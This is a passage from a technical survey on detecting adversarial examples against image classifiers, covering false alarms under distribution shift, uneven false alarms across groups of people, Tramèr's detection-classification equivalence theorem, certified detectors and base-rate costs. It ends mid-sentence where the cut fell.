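Even two results at a 5% false-alarm rate may not be comparable, because they may measure different things. Yun and colleagues report that, in the same tests, RLT flagged 90.5% of images altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack, while the system as a whole stopped 96.1% because the classifier still labelled some of the unflagged images correctly. The attacker's knowledge makes a much larger difference. At a 5% false-alarm rate and changes of up to 8 steps per pixel value, the system stopped 99.3% of ordinary PGD attacks but only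 21% to 23% of those designed to evade the detector.

The size of the permitted change can affect the false-alarm rate. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a detector that caught every attack in its MNIST tests, at every size of $L_2$ change tried. Its false-alarm rate was below 3% for changes of up to 0.2, but rose to about 17% at a size of 1.0 and to 80% at 3.0, where the detector is of little use even though it catches every attack.

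Some researchers choose the threshold after seeing how the detector performs against the attacks. *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (2021) describes a detector based on a conditional variational autoencoder and, for one of its measures, uses the threshold that minimises the sum of false alarms, missed attacks and the classifier's errors on clean images. This sum has a theoretical use, and *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) shows that an AUC alone gives no useful limit on it. But a defender who must set the threshold before the attacks arrive can't choose it this way.

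Two detectors tested on the same clean images and the same attacks can sometimes be ranked even when their results are reported at different false-alarm rates. If one catches 90% of attacks at 1% false alarms and the other catches 85% at 5%, the first is better at both rates, because loosening a detector's threshold never reduces the share of attacks it catches. The first would therefore catch at least 90% at 5% false alarms, and the second at most 85% at 1%. If the second instead catches 95% at 5%, they can't be ranked without results at more false-alarm rates.

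## False alarms on unusual but legitimate images

A calibrated threshold guarantees a false-alarm rate only if new images are exchangeable with the calibration images, so the guarantee no longer applies when the camera, the weather, the compression or the people in the pictures change. A generative model measures how unfamiliar an image is, not whether someone altered it on purpose, so an unaltered photo of a street in fog can score as unfamiliar as an adversarial example.

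### How a small shift multiplies false alarms

Suppose that the scores of clean images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. A new camera adds a little grain, which raises every score by 1. An image now triggers an alarm if its score on the old camera would have been above 1.33, and 9.2% of a bell curve lies above that point. In general, for a target rate $\alpha$ and a shift of $\Delta$ standard deviations,

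$$\text{false-alarm rate} = 1 - \Phi(z_\alpha - \Delta),$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the original threshold and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the bell curve below $z$.

The same shift multiplies the false alarm rate more when the threshold is stricter. It raises a 5% rate about fivefold, to 26%, but a 0.1% rate about eighteenfold, to 1.8%. With the original 1% threshold, if one image in ten comes from the new camera, the overall rate rises only to 1.8%, but images from that camera account for half of all false alarms.

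A distribution shift can also lower anomaly scores. Blur and fog remove fine detail, which tends to make an image more likely under a density model such as PixelCNN. A likelihood threshold might therefore flag fewer foggy images than clear ones, and it would probably miss more attacks on the foggy ones.

### Measurements on altered and restyled images

Yun and colleagues measured the effect on their detector, RLT. Like detectors built on generative models, it learns what is normal from clean images alone, though it is not a generative model itself. They set its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then tested it on harmlessly altered ones. They also calculated a new threshold for each kind of alteration.

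| Alteration | False alarms, original threshold | False alarms, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

A separate test added random noise to images and kept only those whose predicted label stayed the same. Noise of 8 steps per pixel value did not noticeably raise the false-alarm rate. At 32 steps, the rate rose from 5% to 17.5% at one threshold and from 1% to 12.4% at a stricter one. The relative increase was again larger at the stricter threshold.

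Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, studied detectors meant to flag images of classes the classifier has never seen. They set each detector's threshold so that it rejected 75% of such images, then counted how many correctly classified images of known classes it also rejected. These included images corrupted by changes such as pixelation and JPEG compression, and restyled images that showed known objects as paintings, toys or origami.

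| Detection statistic | Ordinary ImageNet | Corrupted | Restyled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence in its label | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| ViM (uses features from a late layer) | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |

The classifier had labelled all of these images correctly, so each rejection would have withheld a right answer. The simplest statistic, the classifier's confidence, was the most robust to the changes. In one example, the classifier was 98% confident in the right label after the picture was zoomed in on an ostrich. ViM rated the original picture as more familiar than 99% of the images from new classes, but the zoomed version as more familiar than only about 62% of them.

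Some of this sensitivity is independent of what a network has learned. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran the detectors on untrained networks with random weights, the detectors still tended to score blurred images as abnormal and noisy ones as normal.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) attributes false alarms partly to how researchers test detectors. Existing benchmarks either leave out altered images of known classes or treat them as images the detector should flag. A detector can therefore score well by reacting to changes in image quality, even though a classifier is supposed to handle those changes.

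### What the corrupted-digit test leaves out

Qin and colleagues tested their reconstruction detectors on Corrupted MNIST, whose digits are altered in ways that hardly affect human readers. They kept the threshold that gave 5% false alarms on clean digits. For each corruption, they reported how often the network was wrong and how often it was wrong without an alarm. The table gives some of their results for the capsule network and adds the share of digits labelled correctly.

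| Corruption | Mislabelled | Mislabelled and not flagged | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 92.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Fog | 83.7% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 12.1% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 10.3% | 4.1% | 89.7% |
| Rotation | 6.5% | 2.2% | 93.5% |
| Dotted line | 4.3% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| JPEG compression | 0.8% | 0.4% | 99.2% |

The detector caught practically all the errors caused by fog, contrast and noise, which would be very useful in a system that must not give wrong answers. The CNN that reconstructs without using the predicted label did worse on the contrast images, where it mislabelled 73.4% of digits and left 49.4% of all digits both mislabelled and unflagged.

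Qin and colleagues do not report how many correctly labelled digits the detector flagged. With a dotted line through the image, the network still read 95.7% of digits correctly, and the detector may have flagged almost none of these or all of them. A detector that flagged every corrupted image would also miss no errors and have the same zeros in the table. The detector probably flagged many correctly labelled digits with noise or added lines, because these are hard to reproduce from a capsule whether or not the label is right. Blur is easier to reproduce, which may be why the detector missed 40% of the errors on blurred digits.

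Qin and colleagues count detecting a corrupted digit as a success, but for someone looking for attacks, flagging one that is still readable is a false alarm.

### Normal tissue missing from the training images

A detector can also raise false alarms on ordinary images if its training set leaves them out. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection*, traced such a case in microscope slides of human tissue. Their detector looks for flaws such as folds, air bubbles, pen marks and blurred areas, not attacks. They trained a diffusion model only on patches of normal tissue, and the detector flags areas that the model denoises badly.

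Many of the false alarms were on fat and lung tissue, which contain large clear spaces. An earlier step, which separates tissue from bare glass by colour saturation, had misclassified much of this tissue as glass and left it out of the training set, so the diffusion model never learned that it was normal. On slides with thick marker ink, the same step kept the ink and discarded ordinary tissue.

To test this explanation, Moutselos and Maglogiannis varied the training set. They divided 16 slides into four groups of four, each with one flawless slide, then trained the detector on three groups at a time, tested it on the fourth, and measured how much tissue it flagged in that group's flawless slide.

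| Training set | Tissue falsely flagged |
|---|---|
| Original, tissue selected by colour saturation | 10.2% |
| Same, with marker ink removed | 10.3% |
| Tissue selected by texture (entropy), ink removed | 1.6% |
| Same, reduced to the size of the ink-free original | 1.3% |
| Tissue selected by a third method, GrandQC | 0.9% |

The improvement came from including the missing tissue. Removing the ink made no difference, and neither did the size of the training set. On one fat-rich breast slide, the flagged share fell from 47% to 7%. Overall, detection of real flaws did not get worse. Recalibration alone would probably not have produced this improvement, because the detector already set its threshold using the slides under test.

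The evidence is strong for these slides, since the result held in all four groups and in a second training run, but it comes from only four flawless slides. On 55 flawless images from other medical centres, the false-alarm rate fell from 22.6% to 17.7%, and the uncertainty was too large to confirm that improvement. Differences in staining did not explain the remaining false alarms.

The new training set helped a nearest-neighbour detector much less, reducing its false-alarm rate from 10.6% to 9.0%. That detector did fairly well on the fat-rich slide but flagged 98% of the only slide made from frozen tissue. A training set broad enough for one detector may therefore be too narrow for another.

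### Uneven false alarms across groups of people

False alarms can be far more common for some groups of people than for others. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, trained six detectors on nearly 3,000 brain scans of healthy people, then applied each with a fixed threshold to scans of other healthy people. False positives were generally most common on scans from weaker 1.5-tesla machines, which had lower image quality and were rare in the training set. In another set of healthy adults, all six wrongly marked more brain tissue as abnormal in older people than in younger ones, and more in men than in women. The age effect probably reflects normal changes in the ageing brain. Better detectors generally showed smaller differences.

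Livanos and Davidson (2024), in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, compared an autoencoder with a detector that maps all normal images close to a single point. They used about 63,000 photographs of faces from two collections. For each detector and attribute, they calculated how often people with the attribute and people without it were flagged, then divided the higher rate by the lower. The ratio was below 1.2 in over 70% of cases.

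Which people were flagged depended on both the detector and the photographs. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the autoencoder flagged people with beards 3.2 times as often as others, while the second detector flagged them 1.3 times as often. In the other collection, which also includes politicians and athletes, the autoencoder's ratio was only 1.06. People wearing hats were among the few groups that both detectors flagged at uneven rates in both collections. Livanos and Davidson's results did not support the simple causal chain they had expected, in which rarity and variable features such as hats make a group's images harder to compress and so cause unfairness.

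A detector can raise more false alarms for one group even when it separates attacks from clean images equally well for every group. In the bell-curve example, this happens if attacks on images from the new camera also score 1 higher, and only the threshold is wrong. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found this pattern in 117 models that detect diseases and other findings in chest X-rays. Within each of two hospitals, no model had a significant racial difference in AUROC. At a shared threshold, however, false-positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding.

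The group with the fewest false positives also tended to have the most missed findings. A similar shift in an attack detector would give the least protection to the group with the fewest false alarms.

### Remedies and the openings they give attackers

Recalibration sets a new threshold on clean images from the new source. It brought all of RLT's false-alarm rates back to about 5%, even for pixelated images. But Yun and colleagues do not report how many attacks RLT still caught at the new thresholds, and a looser threshold can let more attacks through. In the bell-curve example, restoring the 1% false-alarm rate on the new camera means raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.33. Suppose attacks on images from the old camera score 4 on average, with the same spread as clean images. If the system uses the new threshold for both cameras, it catches 75% of these attacks, down from 95%.

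Separate thresholds for each camera avoid this loss, but an attacker who can make an image appear to come from the noisier camera gets the looser threshold. Thresholds for different groups of people carry a similar risk, and the detector would also need to know which group a person belongs to.

Recalibrating on incoming images creates another weakness, because some of them may be adversarial. With 999 calibration images and a 1% false-alarm target, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, so an attacker who gets ten high-scoring images into the calibration set can raise the threshold to the lowest of those ten scores. Someone has to check that the new images are clean, which is difficult if the adversarial changes are imperceptible.

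Calibrating on a broader set of clean images reduces false alarms without requiring a new threshold for every condition. Yun and colleagues tested this by calibrating on one harmless alteration or on several together, and averaged the results over 12 combinations of image set and classifier.

| Calibration images | False alarms, cropped | False alarms, flipped | False alarms, noisy | Attacks detected |
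|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped only | 5.0% | 26.6% | 22.3% | 96.1% |
| Flipped only | 23.7% | 5.0% | 23.3% | 97.8% |
| Noisy only | 65.6% | 54.3% | 5.0% | 79.8% |
| All three | 5.6% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 88.4% |

Calibrating on all three kept false alarms near 5%, but the detector missed three to five times as many attacks as when calibrated only on cropped or flipped images. Calibrating on noisy images alone was worse in almost every respect, so more false alarms do not always bring better detection. This experiment compared each altered image with its original. A detector in use does not have the original, so the figures illustrate the trade-off but can't be used to predict RLT's performance.

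Training on more varied images can improve the model itself, as it did with the tissue slides. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar images, also reports that training on artificially altered images helps, including when the test contains altered images of known classes. But a model trained to accept grain and compression may also accept adversarial changes that resemble them.

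Tests can also account for shifts directly. If a detector suddenly flags most images from one camera, a dirty lens is a more likely cause than an attack on every picture, so the system could relax its threshold until someone has checked. But an attacker could then send many odd, harmless images to get the threshold relaxed before the real attack.

Another option is a score that depends on what an image shows and largely ignores its style and quality. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes one and reports that it is more reliable than existing scores on altered images of known classes. However, in *OpenOOD v1.5*'s tests, even the method that performed best on altered images had its AUROC fall from 0.73 to 0.66 when the benchmark included them.

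An adversarial change also alters an image's appearance without changing what it shows, so a score that ignores such alterations may miss the attack.

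## Why robust detection is about as hard as robust classification

Attackers who knew about the detectors described so far defeated many of them, at least in part. A different statistic might do better, but a theorem in Florian Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* limits how well any detector is likely to do. It shows that a detector that withstands every attack up to a given size can be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack up to half that size. The classifier would be far too slow to use. But robust classifiers have proved very hard to build, so a claim of a very robust detector deserves as much suspicion as a claim of a very robust classifier. The theorem applies whatever the detector computes, whereas Fetaya and colleagues' counterexample concerns density models.

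### Rejected clean images count as errors

The theorem treats the classifier and detector as one system $f$, which gives each image either a label or a rejection, written $\bot$. For a clean image $x$ with true label $y$, the system must label $x$ itself correctly. It must also either reject or correctly label every altered image $\hat{x}$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. The share of clean images for which it fails is the robust risk with detection:

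$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(x) \ne y \ \text{ or } \ f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\right]$$

The first requirement rules out a system that rejects everything, and it makes every false alarm count as an error. Suppose a classifier labels 92.84% of clean images correctly and the detector flags 14% of those, much as in the white-box test by Wang and colleagues. The system then answers

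$$0.9284 \times 0.86 \approx 79.8\%$$

of clean images correctly. Even if the detector caught every attack, the system's robust accuracy (one minus the risk) could not exceed 80%. That is well below the 93.6% clean accuracy of the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison, so a detector this strict gives up more correct answers on clean images than adversarial training does.

The measure is also lenient in that it does not penalize rejecting an altered image, however slight the alteration. A system that rejected every photograph with one faintly changed pixel could score perfectly. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) therefore adds a loss, which the user can choose, for rejecting altered images.

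### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose a detector withstands changes of up to 8 steps per pixel value. The new classifier has to withstand changes of up to 4. Given an input $\hat{x}$, it runs the detector's system and uses the label if the system returns one. If the system rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all images within 4 steps of $\hat{x}$ for one that the system accepts and uses that image's label, or guesses if there is none.

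To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on a clean image $x$, and an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to $\hat{x}$. There are three cases.

- The system accepts $\hat{x}$. Since $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, its label must be correct.
- The system rejects $\hat{x}$, but the search finds an accepted image $x'$. Then $x'$ is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$, so its label must be correct too.
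- The search finds nothing. This can't happen, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the system accepts it.

The last case depends on counting false alarms as errors. If the detector could freely reject clean images, the search might not find an image that the detector accepts.

The new classifier is therefore at least as robust at $\epsilon/2$ as the detector is at $\epsilon$, and at least as accurate on clean images. It needs no more training images because it reuses the trained detector unchanged. However, finding an image that the detector accepts is difficult. Within 4 steps of a CIFAR-10 image, each of the 3,072 pixel values has up to nine options, so there are up to about $10^{2931}$ images to search. Gradient descent may find an accepted one, but it isn't guaranteed to.

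Tramèr compares the argument to a standard result about error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. The receiver can always detect one or two errors, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one error by choosing the nearest valid message. If two errors turn 000 into 011, the receiver wrongly chooses 111. In this analogy, clean images are the valid messages and adversarial changes are the errors.

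### Turning a classifier into a detector

The theorem also has a converse. Given a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$, one can build a detector that searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of the input and rejects the input if the classifier labels any of them differently. Suppose an attacker moves a clean image by up to $\epsilon$ and changes the label the classifier gives it. The image halfway between the clean image and the altered one is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels this halfway image correctly because it is robust that close to the clean image, so the search finds a disagreement and the detector rejects the input.

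Robust detection and robust classification are therefore equally hard, apart from the computation and a factor of two in the size of the attack. That factor favors detectors, but in this construction it brings many false alarms, because the detector rejects every clean image that the classifier labels correctly but not robustly. The accuracy of Bunzel's most robust model falls from 93.6% to 75.28% under attacks of up to 8 steps. The construction would turn this model into a detector for attacks of up to 16 steps that rejects at least 18% of clean images.

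By the theorem, limits on robust classifiers also apply to detectors, with distances adjusted by the factor of two. For example, Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for certain tasks, any classifier that is accurate on clean inputs must be vulnerable to attack. The same trade-off therefore holds for detectors on those tasks.

The theorem requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so that two changes of size $\epsilon/2$ never add up to more than $\epsilon$. The usual distances between images meet this requirement, but the proof doesn't cover attacks that use an adversarial patch, a visible block of altered pixels. Patch size doesn't obey the triangle inequality, because two small patches in opposite corners don't combine into one patch of twice the size.

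### What 14 published detectors implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check the results of 14 published detectors. Where a paper did not report a robust error directly, Tramèr bounded it by adding the false-alarm rate (FPR), the share of missed attacks (FNR) and the classifier's ordinary error on clean images:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) \le \mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{FNR} + R(f)$$

The sum may count some images twice, for example a clean image that the classifier mislabels and the detector also flags, so the true risk may be lower.

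For example, a detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021 flagged at most 20% of clean CIFAR-10 images and missed at most 19% of attacks designed to evade it, with changes of up to 4 in $L_2$ size. The classifier mislabelled 5% of clean images. These error rates add up to 44%, which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56%. If the attacks in that test were close to the worst possible, a slow classifier could reach 56% against changes of up to 2. The best robust classifier that Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

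The same detector's results on MNIST were even less plausible. They implied a robust accuracy of at least 74% against $L_2$ changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed changes that large can usually replace the image with one of a different digit.

The next table covers detectors tested on CIFAR-10, most of them from earlier sections. It also includes one by Roth and colleagues that adds noise to the input and measures how the classifier's output changes. The classifier figures are those Tramèr used for comparison, and "steps" are per pixel value.

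| Detector | Largest attack | Robust accuracy implied at half that size | Best classifier at half that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | $L_2$ 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Kernel density | $L_2$ 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| ADA | $L_2$ 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | $L_2$ 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Mahalanobis | 20 steps | at least 81% | 59% |
| Generative classifiers of Li and colleagues | 26 steps | at least 80% | 44% |
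| Roth and colleagues | 8 steps | at least 66% | 79% |

Of the 14 detectors, 12 implied a classifier more robust than any then known, though none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Later evaluations defeated many of these detectors.

Tramèr may have read stronger claims into some of the surveyed papers than were intended. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that did not take the detector into account, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of worst-case performance. A paper that claims only to catch attackers who are unaware of the detector does not claim robustness, so the theorem counts against its results only if they are read as evidence of general robustness.

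### Certified detectors

Certified defences avoid this problem because they come with a proof that no attack within the limit succeeds on a given image. Their results match the theory closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier from Zhang and colleagues (2020) has a proven accuracy of 39% against changes of up to 4 steps, and a certified detector from Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) has 37% against changes of up to 8. When both limits are doubled, the classifier's proven accuracy is 33% and the detector's is 32%.

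This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Tramèr points out that unlimited computation would clearly help with certification, since one could prove a classifier's robustness on an image by checking every possible alteration, so a certified detector that far outperformed the best certified classifier would not have been very surprising. The figures do show that a twofold advantage is achievable in practice, because the 2021 detector is fast enough to use.

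Certified classifiers also offer a practical version of the converse construction. The system tries to certify each input and rejects any it cannot certify. An adversarial example that started from a robustly classified image always fails certification. Some clean images also fail because the proof method is too weak to show that the classifier is robust on them, and this adds false alarms.

### The comparison with classifiers of 2026

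Robust classifiers have improved since the survey. The best result Tramèr cited for changes of up to 4 steps on CIFAR-10 was about 79%, from a model trained without extra images. The most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reaches 75.28% against changes twice as large, though some of the progress may come from additional training data.

No model in Bunzel's comparison can still reach two of the implied results, 81% at 10 steps for Mahalanobis distance and 80% at 13 steps for the generative classifiers. Accuracy under attack cannot rise when the attacker is allowed larger changes, so none of these models can exceed 75.28% at either size. The comparison limited the change to each pixel value, so it doesn't update the $L_2$ rows of the table.

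A result that fails the check is probably wrong, but as classifiers get better, the check catches fewer exaggerated claims. RLT classified 88.7% of clean images correctly at a 5% false-alarm rate and stopped 99.3% of ordinary attacks of up to 8 steps. If those attacks were the worst possible, its robust accuracy would be at least 88%, and so would that of a slow classifier at 4 steps. In 2021 this would have been 9 points above the best known result. Today it may not be above it, because the accuracy of Bunzel's most robust model at 4 steps is between 75.28% and 93.6%. RLT could therefore pass the check today, even though it stopped at most 23% of attacks designed to evade it.

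### Does it matter that the classifier is slow?

The most obvious objection is that the classifier in the proof is too slow to run, so a good detector might exist without making a usable classifier possible. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, constructed a task for which a highly robust classifier exists but, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn it. Tramèr's theorem doesn't show that robust detection is hard for such a task, because a detector would imply only a slow classifier, which is consistent with that hardness result.

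Tramèr replies that these tasks are unnatural. People recognise photographs quickly and small changes do not fool them, so some efficient method must exist. Robust classification of photographs seems to be limited by a shortage of data. Adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images while doing much worse on new ones, which suggests that more computation alone would not help. The slow classifier needs no more data than the detector, so it should be nearly as hard to obtain as a fast one.

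This reply is weaker now than it was in 2022, because diffusion classifiers, though slow, have since proved about as robust as the best adversarially trained models. But many of the surveyed detectors implied far greater robustness than that.

Theory gives some support to both sides. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that extra computation after the input arrives can make a defence stronger than any model fixed in advance. Its examples are artificial tasks in which a question can have many valid answers, and the proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions. Detection might not benefit in the same way. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof that, for some tasks of this kind, detecting adversarial inputs is strictly harder than correcting the answers. The paper describes producing an answer and verifying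 one as equivalent in classification, where there are few possible answers.

### Attackers with limited knowledge or resources

Another objection is that real attackers may not know the detector. The theorem concerns whether a successful attack exists within the limit, even if it is hard to find, and the proof does not carry over to attackers with limited knowledge. If an attacker fools the slow classifier, the classifier's own search may have found the image that fools the detector, and the attacker might never have found it. A detector can therefore stop every attacker of a limited kind without implying a breakthrough in classification.

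Some guarantees rely on such limits. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) considers a server that shows users only its final answer, which may be a refusal. Its guarantee is that an attacker with limited resources has only a negligible chance of finding a successful attack, even if one exists.

Gluch and colleagues show that a large advantage in computing power can decide whether an attacker or a defender wins in classification. Suppose one side has a computing budget of $S$ operations and the other has well below $\sqrt{S}$, for instance a trillion against much less than a million. For every task that is not too hard to learn, at least one of two things is possible. Either an attacker with the larger budget can produce inputs that every defender with the smaller budget mostly mislabels and cannot tell from ordinary ones, or a defender with the larger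 budget can publish a system that withstands every attacker with the smaller budget. The result does not cover similar budgets.

The protection lasts only as long as the assumption about the attacker holds. PixelCNN's detection rate fell from 99.7% to 0% once the attacker had the density model. Making attacks harder is a more modest aim, and the theorem does not rule it out. D-AD, for example, forced white-box attackers to make larger changes, which are more likely to be visible.

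### A proof that attacks can be detected

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) appears to suggest otherwise. It claims the first theoretical guarantees of when detection must succeed, arguing that attacks unavoidably leave inconsistencies between two representations of an image.

The detector represents each image in two ways, first by the classifier's features and then by its pixel values, each replaced with a nearby prime number. With two decimal places, a pixel value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41. A secret bit for each pixel value decides whether the result is 0.37 or 0.41. Changing 0.38 to 0.385 has no effect, because both become 38. The detector finds the image's nearest neighbours in each representation and compares the two groups using the Gromov-Wasserstein distance (GW), which measures how well the distances within one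 group match those within the other. An attack should disturb the neighbours in feature space more than those in the prime representation, so the mismatch should change.

The main theorem states that, with high probability,

$$\left|\mathrm{GW}^2_{\text{adv}} - \mathrm{GW}^2_{\text{clean}}\right| \ge \tau, \qquad \tau = \max\{L_{\text{adv}} - U_{\text{clean}},\; L_{\text{clean}} - U_{\text{adv}},\; 0\},$$

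where $L$ and $U$ are lower and upper bounds on the mismatch for attacked and clean images. If $\tau$ is positive and the detector can estimate the mismatch to within $\tau/3$, a threshold halfway between the two ranges makes no errors whenever the bounds hold. But if the ranges overlap, $\tau$ is zero and the theorem says only that a difference is not negative. The guarantee therefore depends on a positive gap, which the proof does not establish for real photographs.

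Kaul and colleagues argue that the gap grows with the size $\varepsilon$ of the attack, roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Their own explicit lower bound for attacked images does the opposite. It has the form

$$2\theta(1-\theta)\left(\Delta - 2\left(c\,\varepsilon + \mathbb{1}\{\text{label changed}\}\right) - D\right)_+^2,$$

where $\theta$ is the share of the neighbours that lie in an outer group, $\Delta$ is the gap between the inner and outer groups before the attack, $D$ is the spread of the neighbours in the prime representation, and $c$ is a constant. The subscript $+$ means that a negative value counts as zero. A larger attack makes the bound smaller, and so does a successful one, since it changes the label. The argument for growth relies on an assumption that limits how far an attack moves the features on average. Such a limit cannot show that an attack must move them far.

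Some of the supporting bounds also require the attack to leave an image's set of nearest neighbours unchanged. The mismatch depends only on distances among those neighbours, so if neither set changes, the mismatch is the same before and after the attack and cannot be used to detect it. The paper does state that its results depend on explicit assumptions and apply only locally.

The detector in the experiments also differs from the one in the theorem. It feeds six measurements into a classifier trained on known attacks. Three of the six are global, meaning they compare the image with the dataset as a whole, which the theory does not cover. The local measurements alone or the global ones alone gave an accuracy of 65% to 83%, compared with 97% to 98% for all six.

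The results are nevertheless strong. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 96.6% of AutoAttack images with changes of up to 8 steps. If the test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the reported figures imply a robust accuracy of about 88%, about the same as RLT's against attackers who ignored it. Against attackers who knew the design but not the secret bits, the detector achieved 84% to 90%. Keeping a key secret is a reasonable defence, but the test was not white-box because the attackers lacked the key, and the results do not show what would happen if it leaked.

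The paper counts ordinary Gaussian blur as an attack, and its detector flagged 73% of blurred images. In a system that receives out-of-focus photographs from honest users, those detections would be false alarms.

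## What false alarms cost when attacks are rare

Researchers often test detectors on similar numbers of clean and adversarial images. In real use, attacks may be far rarer, and then even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than correct ones.

### The chance that an alarm is genuine

Let $p$ be the base rate, the share of incoming images that are adversarial, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. A share $pd$ of all images is adversarial and flagged, and a share $(1-p)f$ is clean and flagged. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

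$$P(\text{adversarial} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}.$$

PixelCNN had a detection rate of 99.7% and a false-alarm rate of 1% against attackers who ignored it. If a service used a detector with those rates and received a million images a day, ten of them adversarial, it would catch practically all ten attacks but also flag about 10,000 clean images. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would be genuine.

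The table shows the effect of other false-alarm rates, assuming a detection rate of 99.7% in every case. This assumption is generous at lower false-alarm rates because a stricter threshold usually misses more attacks.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Genuine alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 140,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
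| 0.001% | 10 | 1 in 2 |

The false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the base rate of attacks, here 1 in 100,000, for half of the alarms to be genuine. Confirming a rate that low would take about 300,000 clean images. Catching more attacks would hardly help, since the detector already catches almost all of them.

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes a detector of adversarial images with a threshold set to keep the false-alarm rate below 5%. The paper sets this limit because most inputs are benign in practice, so a detector with many false alarms would be useless for many security tasks. In the invented service, a rate of 5% would still mean 50,000 false alarms a day.

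### The argument in intrusion detection

The calculation is well known in intrusion detection, the detection of attacks on computer networks. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied it to a small installation. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare attacks are.

Axelsson imagines an installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are genuine. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and at most 2% of alarms are genuine. The anomaly detectors in Axelsson's comparison all had false-alarm rates at least ten times the required 1 in 100,000.

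In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) found that most false-alarm rates were still around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000. Erbacher considered a network that received about 120 million packets of data an hour and a detector that falsely flagged 0.37% of them. If each analyst could investigate 12 alarms an hour, the network would need about 37,000 analysts on duty at all times. This is an extreme case, because it treats every packet as a separate decision and every alarm as a separate investigation. Analysts may be able to dismiss many false alarms at a glance, but Erbacher points out that nobody has validated this.

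Less extreme cases show the same problem. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious computer commands that raised far more false alarms than its developers expected, and they later traced the excess to the base rate. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large site where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

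If each person reviewed 12 alarms an hour, the image service would need about 100 people working eight-hour shifts to review its 10,000 daily alarms. At ten seconds per image, four people could check whether the images match their labels. They could correct wrong labels, but they often couldn't tell whether someone had altered the image.

### When a detector is worth its false alarms

Acting on an alarm that is probably false can still be sensible if a missed attack is expensive enough. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, recommend comparing detectors by their expected cost. If a false alarm costs $C_F$ and a missed attack costs $C_M$, the expected cost per input is

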